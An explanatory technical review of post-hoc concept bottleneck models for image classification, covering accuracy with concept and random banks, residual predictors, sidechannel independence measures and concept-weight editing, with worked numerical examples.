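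The researchers suspect that the concept bank is too coarse for CIFAR-100's finer classes. For instance, concepts such as "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness" won't help to tell maples from oaks, which are separate classes in the dataset. Some of each accuracy gap may also come from PCBM's sparsity penalty, which they tuned separately for each dataset. Refitting the class predictor without the penalty would show how much of the loss is due to missing concepts.

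### Why eight concepts can be enough

A linear classifier with $K$ classes picks the class with the highest output, so only the differences between the class weight vectors matter, and these span at most $K-1$ directions. Separating malignant from benign lesions therefore takes only one direction. This makes the AUROC of 0.947 from only eight concepts, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call striking, less surprising.

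The model can therefore classify accurately as long as some weighted sum of the eight concept vectors points roughly along the direction in which the backbone already separates the two diagnoses. This is easy to meet here because the backbone was trained on HAM10000 and the eight signs are linked to the diagnosis. A vector that separates lesions with a blue-whitish veil from lesions without one will probably point partly towards "malignant", even if the backbone barely represents the veil.

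The HAM10000 figures may also be too high for both models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues held out a fifth of the images for testing, but they used a backbone that others had already trained. If that training included some of the held-out images, the backbone would separate the diagnoses better on those images than on images of new patients.

ISIC is a harder test because it reuses the same backbone and concept vectors on a different collection. The researchers trained the class predictor on 2,000 lesions and tested it on 500, of which 100 were malignant. The direction that separates the diagnoses may be different for these images. The linear probe can use the whole embedding to find that direction, while PCBM can only combine its eight concept vectors.

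### Accuracy with text concepts

Concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder were more accurate than those from labeled images on all three datasets where the researchers tried both.

| Dataset | Labeled bank | Text bank | Original model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.777 (170 concepts) | 0.833 (206) | 0.888 | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.520 (170) | 0.600 (527) | 0.701 | 44% |
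| COCO-Stuff | 0.741 (170) | 0.755 (822) | 0.770 | 48% |

The text banks are larger, and their concepts come from the class names, so the table can't separate the effect of size from the effect of relevance to the classes. On CIFAR-10 the text bank has only 36 more concepts, which suggests that relevance matters more there. But relevant concepts can be near-synonyms of the class names, such as "canine" for the dog class, which add accuracy without explaining much.

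On COCO-Stuff, the 822 text vectors could in principle span most of the embedding's 1,024 dimensions. The remaining gap may therefore be due more to the penalty, or to overlap between the text vectors, than to the number of concepts.

### An ordinary concept bottleneck on the same birds

Yuksekgonul and colleagues could also train an ordinary concept bottleneck model on CUB, the only one of these datasets with concept labels on its training images. They gave it the same frozen ResNet18, the same 112 concepts and a linear class predictor, and trained it with Koh and colleagues' joint method. It reached an accuracy of 0.629, compared with 0.588 for PCBM and 0.612 for the original network. The concept labels can't have changed the frozen embedding, so they presumably helped by guiding the training of the layers on top.

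This small lead required 112 labels for every training photograph. When the researchers reduced the number of labels, the ordinary bottleneck needed about 20 times as many as PCBM to reach a similar accuracy. PCBM's bird concepts take 11,200 labels, so the ordinary bottleneck would need about 224,000, enough to annotate about 2,000 photographs in full.

The comparison may be too favourable to PCBM when concept labels are scarce. With 11,200 concept labels, the ordinary bottleneck has only 100 annotated photographs for 200 species. If it trained on those photographs alone, its training data covered at most half of the species, while PCBM's class predictor could learn from the species labels of the whole training set.

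Both models are also far less accurate than Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck, which classified about 80% of the bird photographs correctly. Koh and colleagues used a different backbone and trained the whole network. On this dataset, the choice and training of the backbone affect accuracy much more than the choice between the two kinds of bottleneck.

### The replication, and a test on sound

In 2024, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, checked the method's three main claims. They generally reproduced the claims that PCBMs preserve the original model's performance and that they don't need datasets with concept labels. They could not reproduce the claim about editing. They also reported that details and code were missing from the original work, and wrote some of the missing parts themselves.

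They then tried the method on sound, using AudioCLIP, a version of CLIP with an added audio encoder. They tested it on UrbanSound8K, which has ten classes of city noise, and ESC-50, which has 50 classes of everyday sounds. They took concept names for the text bank from the class lists of both datasets and from the AudioSet ontology, a catalogue of sound types.

| Model | UrbanSound8K | ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|
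| Original model | 0.613 | 0.670 |
| PCBM with text concepts | 0.558 | 0.280 |
| PCBM without text concepts | 0.411 | 0.400 |

Midavaine and colleagues took these results as support for the main claim, but only one of the four PCBM figures is close to the original model's accuracy. On ESC-50, accuracy with the text concepts is less than half the original model's. The hybrid version, which also reads the embedding directly, reached at most 0.41 there. It should do much better, since the original model achieves 0.67 with the same embedding, so something probably went wrong in training too.

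### PCBM-ReD almost closes the gap

In 2026, Gong and colleagues compared several bottlenecks on the same CLIP ResNet-50 backbone. They included Label-free CBM, which trains its concept layer to match CLIP's image–text similarities; VLG-CBM, which gets its concept labels from an object detector; and PCBM-ReD, their own sparse-decomposition method.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
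| Linear probe | 88.80% | 70.10% | 72.14% |
| PCBM | 84.50% | 56.00% | 63.63% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.40% | 65.13% | 62.40% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.63% | 66.48% | 66.03% |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.61% | 70.03% | 72.01% |

PCBM-ReD stays within 0.2 percentage points of the linear probe on all three datasets. The PCBM accuracies differ from those originally reported with text concepts, 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. The linear probe's accuracies are almost identical in the two sets of results, so the concept bank or the training settings probably differ. A difference of a few points between methods from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

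With a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14), PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe and 85.72% for LaBo, the earlier bottleneck model that uses CLIP text vectors. It trailed the linear probe most on skin lesions (81.39% against 83.18%) and satellite images (93.31% against 94.98%). Gong and colleagues suspect that general-purpose vision-language models lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours precisely.

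These results include ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had left open whether bottlenecks with human-made concepts could handle a task that large. PCBM-ReD reached 84.48%, compared with 83.90% for the linear probe. Its small lead probably comes from the head start that the class-name embeddings give its class weights.

PCBM-ReD's high accuracy is unsurprising, because Gong and colleagues choose concepts whose text embeddings together reconstruct the image embeddings well. When they varied the size of the concept bank on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, average accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and hardly improved beyond 300, and the number of concepts needed did not depend on the number of classes. One explanation is that about 300 text vectors cover most of the directions in which the image embeddings vary. This explanation doesn't depend on what the concepts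 mean, so vectors without any meaning might work just as well.

### Random vectors in place of concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this in June 2026, with a set-up similar to an earlier one by Midavaine and colleagues. They replaced the concept bank with random vectors, drawing each entry from a standard normal distribution and then scaling each vector to length 1. They kept the vectors fixed and trained only the class predictor, a single linear layer with an elastic-net penalty, much like PCBM's.

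They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a CLIP ResNet-50, on CUB with a ResNet18, and on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, with a small convolutional network. For each dataset, they increased the number of random vectors until it slightly exceeded the size of the largest real bank. The real banks came from PCBM, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, with concepts from sources such as BRODEN, ConceptNet and GPT-3.

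On all four datasets, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Real concept banks were only marginally more accurate than random banks of the same size. The researchers also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the embeddings from the scores on the random vectors. Its error fell steadily as they added vectors, so the scores retained more of the embedding.

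The right baseline for PCBM's 52% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is the accuracy achieved with 170 random vectors, rather than the 1% expected from guessing. A meaningful concept bank may be only slightly more accurate than the random vectors.

This test did not include the skin datasets. Eight random vectors would preserve much less of a long embedding than 170 would, unless the embeddings vary in only a few directions. Testing eight random vectors on the same Inception backbone would take little compute. If they scored well below 0.947, the skin concepts would at least have captured directions that matter for the diagnosis.

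### Why random scores preserve so much

Random scores work because they approximately preserve the distances between embeddings. Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of two images, and let $r_1, \dots, r_K$ be random vectors with independent standard normal entries. The difference between the two images' scores on one vector, $r_i\cdot a - r_i\cdot b$, is on average zero, and its variance is $\lVert a-b\rVert^2$. The average of the squared differences,

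$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i\cdot a - r_i\cdot b)^2,$$

is therefore an estimate of the squared distance between the embeddings. Its typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/K}$, which is 50% for 8 vectors, 11% for 170 and 5% for 822. Scaling the vectors to length 1, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did, makes little difference, because long random vectors all have nearly the same length to begin with.

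The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this from a single pair to all pairs in a dataset. A $K$ of the order of $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep every squared distance among $N$ embeddings within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its true value. This bound doesn't depend on the embedding dimension, and doubling the number of images hardly changes it. However, it is conservative, requiring several hundred vectors for 50,000 images even with a loose tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so it doesn't fully explain why smaller random banks work.

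Dot products survive in the same way as distances, and a linear probe's output for a class is a dot product. If the probe's weight vector for the class is $v$, then

$$v\cdot a \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i\cdot v)(r_i\cdot a).$$

A class predictor on random scores can therefore approximate the probe by giving score $i$ the weight $(r_i\cdot v)/K$. Training can find better weights by adapting them to the directions in which the embeddings vary.

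### Recovering the original classifier exactly

The approximation becomes exact with enough random vectors. For the embedding $a = (3,4)$, a probe with class weights $(2,1)$ outputs $2\times3 + 1\times4 = 10$.

Suppose the class predictor receives only the scores on two random vectors, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,1)$. The scores are $3+8 = 11$ and $-3+4 = 1$. With weights of 1 and −1, the predictor outputs $11 - 1 = 10$, the same as the probe.

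This works for every image, because

$$1\,(1,2) - 1\,(-1,1) = (2,1).$$

The random vectors, multiplied by these weights, sum to the probe's weight vector. For the embedding $(5,-2)$, the probe outputs $10 - 2 = 8$. The random scores are $1$ and $-7$, which give the same result: $1 - (-7) = 8$.

If someone labels the random vectors "stripes" and "snow", the explanation of the model's output for $(3,4)$ will be $+11$ from stripes and $-1$ from snow. The arithmetic is correct, and this looks like any other PCBM explanation, but neither score measures stripes or snow.

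A single random vector would not be enough. The embeddings $(3,4)$ and $(11,0)$ both score 11 on the vector $(1,2)$, but the probe's outputs for them are 10 and 22. A class predictor given only this score cannot tell the two images apart.

The number of random vectors needed to recover a linear classifier exactly depends on how many directions the embeddings vary in, which can be far fewer than the number of entries. For example, if embeddings have three entries and the third is always the sum of the first two, they all lie on a plane, and two random vectors are enough. If the embeddings lie in an $m$-dimensional linear subspace, $K \ge m$ random vectors recover the classifier exactly with probability 1. The class weights follow from the pseudoinverse formula that Schmalwasser and colleagues derived for such scores.

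Real embeddings may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, instead of a flat subspace. For a manifold of dimension $m$ in a $d$-dimensional embedding space, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma that requires

$$K = O\!\left(\frac{m\,\log\!\big(dVR\,\tau^{-1}\varepsilon^{-1}\big)\,\log(p^{-1})}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

random vectors to preserve all distances within a fraction $\varepsilon$, with a failure probability of $p$. Here $V$ is the manifold's volume, $R$ describes how regular it is, and $1/\tau$ is larger if it bends more sharply. The number of vectors grows in proportion to $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$, so a long embedding needs few random vectors if its intrinsic dimension is low.

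For a curved manifold, however, the argument needs a class predictor flexible enough to undo the projection, such as a small neural network. PCBM's class predictor is linear, so only the linear argument applies to it directly. The theory explains how random banks can be accurate, and the experiments show that they were accurate on these four datasets.

### What accuracy establishes

High accuracy shows that the bank retains the information the task needs, in a form the class predictor can use. If a PCBM falls 18 percentage points short of the linear probe on CIFAR-100, the scores or the penalty must be discarding useful information, and its builder can add concepts or weaken the penalty.

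Accuracy doesn't show that a score measures the concept it is named after. If we swapped the names "blue-whitish veil" and "regular streaks" in the finished skin model, every score, weight and prediction would stay the same. The AUROC would still be 0.947, but the explanations would name the wrong signs.

A model's task accuracy doesn't show whether its concept scores match their names. Low accuracy doesn't mean the names are wrong, because a concept bank might measure "blurriness" and "snow" perfectly and still be useless for telling maples from oaks. The names have to be checked in another way, such as by measuring the accuracy of each concept's own classifier on held-out images. Using such direct tests, researchers have found scores that don't match their names in models with near-perfect task accuracy.

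The random control doesn't prove that real banks are as meaningless as random ones, since two banks can be equally accurate for different reasons. Extra information in the scores, known as "leakage", isn't necessarily a fault either. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable is often inconclusive, and that trying to eliminate it would make concept-based models impractical under common real-world constraints. This is a reasonable defence of using leaky models, but a model's accuracy still doesn't show what its scores mean.

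### Making accuracy a harder test

The simplest improvement is to report the accuracy of a random bank of the same size alongside that of the real one, because the difference measures how much the choice of vectors adds. The gap to the linear probe only measures how much accuracy the bottleneck loses.

Changing the model can also make accuracy more informative. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a "linearity problem" that lets recent models bypass the bottleneck entirely. When both the concept scores and the classifier are linear, the classifier can undo the projection and work with the embedding itself. They insert a nonlinear layer between the scores and the classifier, and argue that accuracy then reflects how relevant the concepts are. To recover the lost accuracy, they also train the model to imitate a linear probe.

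For example, a layer could replace negative scores with zero. For the embedding $(5,-2)$, the random scores 1 and −7 would become 1 and 0. The weights that reproduced the probe would then give 1 instead of 8, so the random bank would no longer match the probe's output with those weights.

However, a larger bank can undo this layer's effect. If the bank also contains $(1,-1)$, the opposite of the second random vector, the score on $(1,-1)$ is 7 and passes through unchanged. Giving that score a weight of 1 restores the output of 8. A random bank is unlikely to contain exact opposites, but with enough vectors the class predictor can combine many clipped scores to similar effect. A nonlinear layer is therefore a stronger safeguard for small banks than for large ones.

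Limiting the number of concepts per class is another option. If a bank contains a vector that points along the probe's weight vector for a class, a single weight reproduces the probe's output for that class. Reproducing that output exactly from random vectors generally takes as many weights as there are directions in which the embeddings vary. Schmalwasser and colleagues used a penalty that encouraged sparse weights, but they compared banks by total size, not by the number of concepts each class used.

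Results from Gong and colleagues suggest that small concept banks are a more demanding test. They compared concepts chosen to reconstruct the image embeddings well with concepts drawn at random from the same pool. The chosen concepts always gave higher accuracy, and the difference was most noticeable when the bank was small. If a model stays accurate with five concepts per class but loses accuracy when random vectors replace them, its concept vectors must capture directions that are especially useful for the task.

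## What does adding a residual predictor restore and hide?

PCBM-h, the hybrid version of PCBM, recovers most of the accuracy that the bottleneck loses, but part of every prediction then comes from numbers that don't correspond to named concepts.

### Fitting what the concepts miss

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train an ordinary PCBM. They then freeze its concept bank and class predictor $g$, and train a residual predictor $r$ to make up for what $g$ gets wrong:

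$$\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x)),\,y\big)\big], \qquad r(f(x)) = w_r^\top f(x) + b_r .$$

Both predictors give one output per class, and the model adds their outputs before the softmax. If $g$ outputs 2.0 for "maple" and 2.3 for "oak" on a photograph of a maple, a residual of 0.5 for "maple" and 0 for "oak" corrects the mistake.

The order of training matters because $g$ and $r$ are both linear in the embedding. With $v_k$ as the effective weight vector of the PCBM for class $k$, and $u_k$ as the residual's weight vector, the hybrid's output is

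$$(v_k + u_k)\cdot f(x) + \text{bias}.$$

The prediction depends only on the sum of $g$ and $r$, so if both were trained together, the penalties would determine how the sum was split between them. The concept weights could shrink to almost nothing while $r$ produced nearly all of the prediction. Fitting $g$ first lets the concept scores account for as much as they can before $r$ is added. It also keeps the concept weights the same in the PCBM and the PCBM-h, so dropping $r$ recovers the original PCBM.

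### How much accuracy returns

| Dataset | PCBM | PCBM-h | Original model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.888 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.701 | 88% |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.770 | 93% |
| CUB birds | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.612 | 92% |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 94% |
| ISIC skin lesions | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 | 76% |

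These results use the concept banks learned from labeled images. The ISIC figure is the least certain because its standard error over ten runs is 0.056, almost as large as the improvement.

The recovery doesn't measure the quality of the concepts. If a linear probe has the weight vector $p_k$ for a class, a residual with $u_k = p_k - v_k$ reproduces the probe exactly, whatever $v_k$ is. A PCBM-h built on random vectors could do the same. The small remaining gaps probably come from the penalty on the residual's weights and from imperfect training.

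Results with text concepts fit this. On CIFAR-10, the text bank raises PCBM's accuracy by almost 6 percentage points but raises the hybrid's only from 0.871 to 0.874. The better bank leaves less for the residual to correct.

### Does the residual step in only when needed?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked whether the residual overrides the concepts by comparing PCBM's and PCBM-h's predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the 170 labeled concepts. When PCBM was confident, the two models usually agreed, and the residual changed the model's confidence less. The residual mostly changed low-confidence predictions, which were often wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that the residual only corrects mistakes, but add that it may dominate when the bottleneck is insufficient.

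The claim that the residual predictor "only" fixes mistakes is hard to believe. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises by 16 percentage points, so at least 16% of predictions must change. If every change fixed a mistake, exactly 16% changed, and the 32% of images that PCBM-h still gets wrong all kept the same wrong class. That would be surprising, because the residual predictor shifts the outputs of 100 classes on every image. Elsewhere in the same analysis, the researchers write "mostly", which is easier to believe.

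Agreement on easy images also doesn't show that concepts drive the decision. On CIFAR-10, PCBM is right on 77.7% of images and the linear probe on 88.8%, so both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 66.5% of images, even though the probe uses no concept scores. A useful control would be to measure how often PCBM and the linear probe agree at each level of confidence. If they agreed as often as PCBM and PCBM-h do, the agreement between PCBM and PCBM-h would only show that the same images are easy for two fairly accurate classifiers.

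The confidence result has a similar weakness. Suppose there are two classes and the residual adds 2 to one class's logit lead. If the lead was 0, the probability of that class rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If it was already 5, the probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.999. The residual contributes the same amount to the logits in both cases, but the softmax makes the change in probability much smaller in the second.

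The analysis did not cover skin lesions, where a doctor would most want to know which part of the model made the diagnosis.

### When the listed concepts point the wrong way

In an invented skin-lesion model, the embedding has three numbers. The first measures blue-whitish veil, the second measures regular streaks, and the third responds to a coloured calibration patch beside the lesion. The concept bank covers the first two. For a lesion with the embedding $(2, 1, 3)$, the concept scores are therefore 2 and 1.

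The class predictor gives the veil a weight of 1.5 towards "malignant" and the streaks a weight of −1. The lead of "malignant" over "benign" is $1.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 2$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

Suppose the training images had patches only beside benign lesions, so the residual learned a weight of −1 on the third number. The residual then contributes −3, and the total lead becomes $2 - 3 = -1$. The probability of malignancy drops to 0.27, and the hybrid predicts "benign". The concept explanation still shows +3 from the veil and −1 from the streaks, which together favor malignancy, and it omits the patch that changed the prediction.

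The residual can also alter the effect of a concept in the bank, because it reads the whole embedding, including the directions of the concept vectors. If the residual's weights were $(-2, 0, 0)$, the net weight on the veil would be $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$. A stronger veil would then make the model less likely to predict "malignant", but the listed weight would still be +1.5. Smaller distortions are probably more common. PCBM's penalty, for example, shrinks the concept weights, and the residual can partly undo this, so the listed weights are too small. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the net effect of concepts may differ in the hybrid.

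A simple precaution is to print the residual's contribution beside those of the concepts, such as veil +3, streaks −1, residual −3. A doctor would still not learn about the patch, but would see that the named signs did not determine the diagnosis.

### Scrambling one path at a time

Later researchers tested reliance on such bypasses directly, by changing one path and leaving the other alone. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, trained networks that pass concept predictions and a small set of unnamed residual values to the same final classifier. They then ran three tests:

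- Replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. Accuracy should rise if the model uses its concepts.
- Replace the predicted concepts with those of another, randomly chosen image. Accuracy should fall if the concepts matter.
- Replace the residual values with random ones. A large fall shows that the model depends on them.

On CIFAR-100, the concepts were the dataset's 20 superclasses, each containing five classes, so even a perfect superclass prediction gives only a one-in-five chance of naming the class.

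| CIFAR-100 model | Normal accuracy | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |
| Plain residual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Residual trained for low mutual information | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The plain residual model loses almost no accuracy when it receives another image's concepts, so its normal predictions barely depend on them. Yet giving it the true concepts raises its accuracy by 12 points, so anyone who tested only corrections would have concluded that the model normally relied on its concepts. The results may differ partly because true labels are exactly 0 or 1, while the swapped-in values are the network's own predictions, which are often uncertain.

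The last model penalizes the mutual information between the concepts and the residual, which is zero only if the two are statistically independent. Zabounidis and colleagues also tried two methods that remove only linear correlations, and on CIFAR-100 both models still scored 0.59 with random concepts.

A model can use a bypass even when no concepts are missing. On the CUB birds, where species-level concept labels identify every species, the plain residual model had an accuracy of 0.79 normally and still reached 0.75 with random concepts. The mutual-information penalty cut accuracy with random concepts to 0.19 and lowered normal accuracy by 3 points.

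These models train the concept and residual paths differently from PCBM-h, so their numbers don't apply to PCBM-h. But the second test would be easy to run on a PCBM-h by adding $g$'s output for one image to $r$'s output for another and checking which image's class the model predicts.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that a residual can decide the prediction by itself even when it shares no information with the concepts. They use "sidechannel" for any path that lets information bypass the concepts, and count PCBM-h among the models that have one.

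Their measure compares two modes of the same model. In default mode, the model works as usual. In bottleneck mode, the sidechannel receives a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which both modes give the same prediction:

$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\text{default}}(x_i) = \hat{y}_{\text{bottleneck}}(x_i)\big].$$

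A score of 1 means that removing the sidechannel's information changes no predictions. With 1,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within about 4.3 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. (The paper's own example gives 2 points, which is too narrow.)

For PCBM-h, bottleneck mode would replace $r(f(x))$ with its average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made almost the same comparison, except that they dropped $r$ completely. Their accuracies imply that at least 16% of CIFAR-100 predictions must change, so the agreement can't exceed 84%. On CIFAR-10, it can't exceed about 91%.

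A high SIS shows that the concepts are sufficient for most predictions, but not that they are necessary. If the concepts and the sidechannel both favour "truck", removing either one doesn't change the prediction. The random-concept test detects this redundancy, so it is worth reporting alongside SIS.

Debot and Marra tested five kinds of sidechannel model, though not PCBM-h, on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on the task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even flexible models on the addition task, where the two digits are the concepts and fully determine the answer.

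They then added a training penalty on the difference between the two modes' outputs. For a linear model on CelebA, the most accurate penalized version reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without the penalty. Many of the unpenalized model's largest weights for the class "young" belonged to unnamed sidechannel values, while the large weights in the penalized model belonged to concepts such as "gray hair".

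On digit addition, the trade-off was much harsher for linear models, which were accurate or independent of the sidechannel, but not both. A weighted sum of concepts can't express every rule. For example, no linear predictor can separate a class that requires exactly one of two concepts to be present, but a sidechannel can supply the missing combinations. A low score can therefore mean that the class predictor is too simple, even when the concepts are complete.

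One comparison model, close to PCBM-h in design, trains its concept part to predict the label by itself and then adds the sidechannel's output to that prediction. On CelebA this improved the SIS only slightly, which suggests that giving the concepts their own training objective doesn't keep reliance on the sidechannel low.

### Other measures, and corrections that reach the residual

Saralajew and colleagues measure a "bypass gap", the model's accuracy minus that of a linear probe trained on its concept scores. On the CUB bird dataset with per-image labels, the gap was 1.0 point for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 15.3 points for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector as well as a score. With species-level labels, the gaps were 3.6 and 7.2 points. Some of the ordinary bottleneck's gap may arise because its own predictor and the probe were trained differently.

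A residual predictor also weakens corrections to single images. In the skin example, correcting the veil score from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 3, but the residual still contributes −3, even if part of that came from the veil. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) address this by modelling concepts and residual values as jointly Gaussian, so that correcting a concept also changes the expected residual. The change equals the size of the correction times the covariance between the concept and the residual, divided by the concept's variance. With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising a concept's value by 2 raises the expected residual by 1.

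They tested this on bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. With 500 residual values, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy. Adding a loss that penalizes wrong predictions after corrections made corrections improve accuracy again. With 20 residual values and this loss, the model reached 68.2% before any corrections, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without a residual, and over 90% once all 22 concepts were correct. A model can therefore have a residual and still benefit from corrections, but only if it is trained for both. PCBM-h's training does not include such a loss.

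### Distilling the opaque model instead

Tapli and colleagues avoid the bypass by using the more accurate model, a linear probe on the backbone's embedding, only as a teacher. They first train a small nonlinear network to predict concept scores from the same embedding, with a vision-language model's image–text similarities as targets. The final classifier takes only the concept scores as input and is trained on both the true labels and the probe's outputs.

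The second part is knowledge distillation. If $z$ is the probe's list of class outputs and $s$ is the classifier's, the usual form of the added loss is

$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(s/T)\big),$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The temperature $T$ makes the teacher's second and third choices more visible. Outputs of 4, 2 and 0 for maple, oak and rose give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=1$, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=2$. The classifier thus learns that this maple looks somewhat like an oak, which the label alone doesn't say.

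| Dataset | Without distillation | With distillation | Linear probe | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 35% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13% |

PCBM-h closes far more of its gap, though on different datasets and with different models. Distillation can help the classifier find better weights for the concept scores, but it can't add information that the scores lack. However, distillation uses the teacher only during training, so every prediction comes from the concept scores alone.

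Much of the gap comes from the nonlinear concept network. A linear version reached 87.96% on ImageNet100 without distillation and 90.37% with it. But linear versions also exceeded 85% when the "concepts" were random strings of letters, whereas irrelevant concepts lowered the nonlinear version's accuracy by about 25 points. The nonlinear scores can still contain class information that the concept names don't describe, and Tapli and colleagues say distilled models need further checks for this.

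Better concept scores helped more than distillation did. In the results above, the target scores came from SAIL, a vision-language model. Replacing SAIL with SigLIP, another vision-language model, while keeping the ResNet-50 backbone raised ImageNet100 accuracy to 90.12%, about one point below the linear probe. With SigLIP and a stronger backbone, the bottleneck reached 96.14% and the probe 96.56%, which leaves very little accuracy for a residual to restore.

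## Can editing concept weights remove a spurious correlation?

Sometimes it can, but the evidence conflicts. In the original experiments, removing a misleading concept and strengthening the others raised accuracy on the affected class by about 9 percentage points. A replication found no such gain, and in a later experiment, removing one concept reduced a class's accuracy to zero.

Users can edit a concept bottleneck in two ways. A local edit changes a concept score for one image, as when a doctor overrules the model's score for a blue-whitish veil. A global edit changes the weight that links a concept to a class, which affects every image. Only a global edit can remove a spurious correlation from the model, but local edits are useful for testing whether the concept scores do what a user expects.

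### Correcting one image at a time

Laguna and colleagues measured how well local edits work by replacing a model's concept predictions with the true labels. They define a model's "intervenability" as the average drop in loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(g(\hat c),\,y) - \mathcal{L}(g(c'),\,y)\big],$$

where $\hat c$ is the list of predicted concepts, $c'$ is the corrected list and $g$ is the class predictor. A positive value means that corrections help.

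One of the models they tested closely resembles PCBM. They trained a probe to predict concepts from a finished network's activations, then trained a class predictor on the probe's output. Correcting the predicted concepts worked well on photographs of animals with 85 attributes, an easy task, and on synthetic data in which the concepts fully determined the class. But when the researchers withheld some of those concepts from the synthetic data, correcting the remaining ones made predictions worse. Adding a residual predictor, as PCBM-h does, did not solve the problem.

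Chest X-rays were a more realistic test. The model had to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were 13 other labels taken from radiologists' reports, such as fracture. With or without a residual, correcting the concepts helped the post-hoc model only slightly, made no difference or made it worse, even though knowing the true labels should make this task much easier.

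Laguna and colleagues suspect that extra class information leaks into the concept scores. Suppose the score for "fracture" also responds to other signs of illness, so that it is typically 0.6 for sick patients and 0.3 for healthy ones. The class predictor gives this score a weight of 10 and predicts "abnormal" when the output is above 4.5. A patient with pneumonia but no fracture scores 0.6, so the output is 6 and the model correctly predicts "abnormal". If a doctor correctly changes the fracture score to 0, this also removes the information about other illness that the model was using, so the output drops to 0 and the prediction becomes "normal".

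PCBM's scores are not probabilities, so a value of 1 for "present" may be far too high or too low. If a concept's scores run from 0.18 to 0.24, for example, 1 is far too high. The average score of images known to show the concept would be a better replacement.

Two remedies change the model. Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned the layers that follow the edited activations to predict well after corrections, which made corrections effective on the X-rays too. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that learns how concepts depend on each other, so correcting one concept can also update related ones that the user hasn't checked. The paper reports much better results after corrections than with a standard concept bottleneck.

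### Pruning a weight, with and without rescaling

For global edits, Yuksekgonul and colleagues use two simple rules. Pruning sets the weight of an unwanted concept to zero for one class. Prune-and-normalize then enlarges the remaining weights to make up for the loss. If $P$ is the set of pruned positive weights and $R$ the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_P\rVert_1}{\lVert w_R\rVert_1}\right).$$

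The absolute weights for the class then have the same total as before. Neither rule requires any images. The researchers considered only positive weights in their experiments.

Suppose a model learned "table" from photographs that all had a dog in them, and now receives a photograph of a table without one.

| Concept | Score | Original weight | After pruning | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
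| Dog | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Legs | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wood | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Output for "table"** | | **1.6** | **1.4** | **2.8** |

If the output for "stove" is 1.8, the original model gets this image wrong. Pruning makes the error slightly worse, because the image has a small positive dog score even without a dog, and that score was raising the output for "table". Rescaling doubles the other two weights and corrects the prediction.

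Pruning alone would help if the dog score were negative. With a score of −0.3, the original output for "table" would be 0.8, and pruning would raise it to 1.4. The effect of pruning therefore depends on where the score's zero point lies, and that point has no particular meaning for PCBM's scores.

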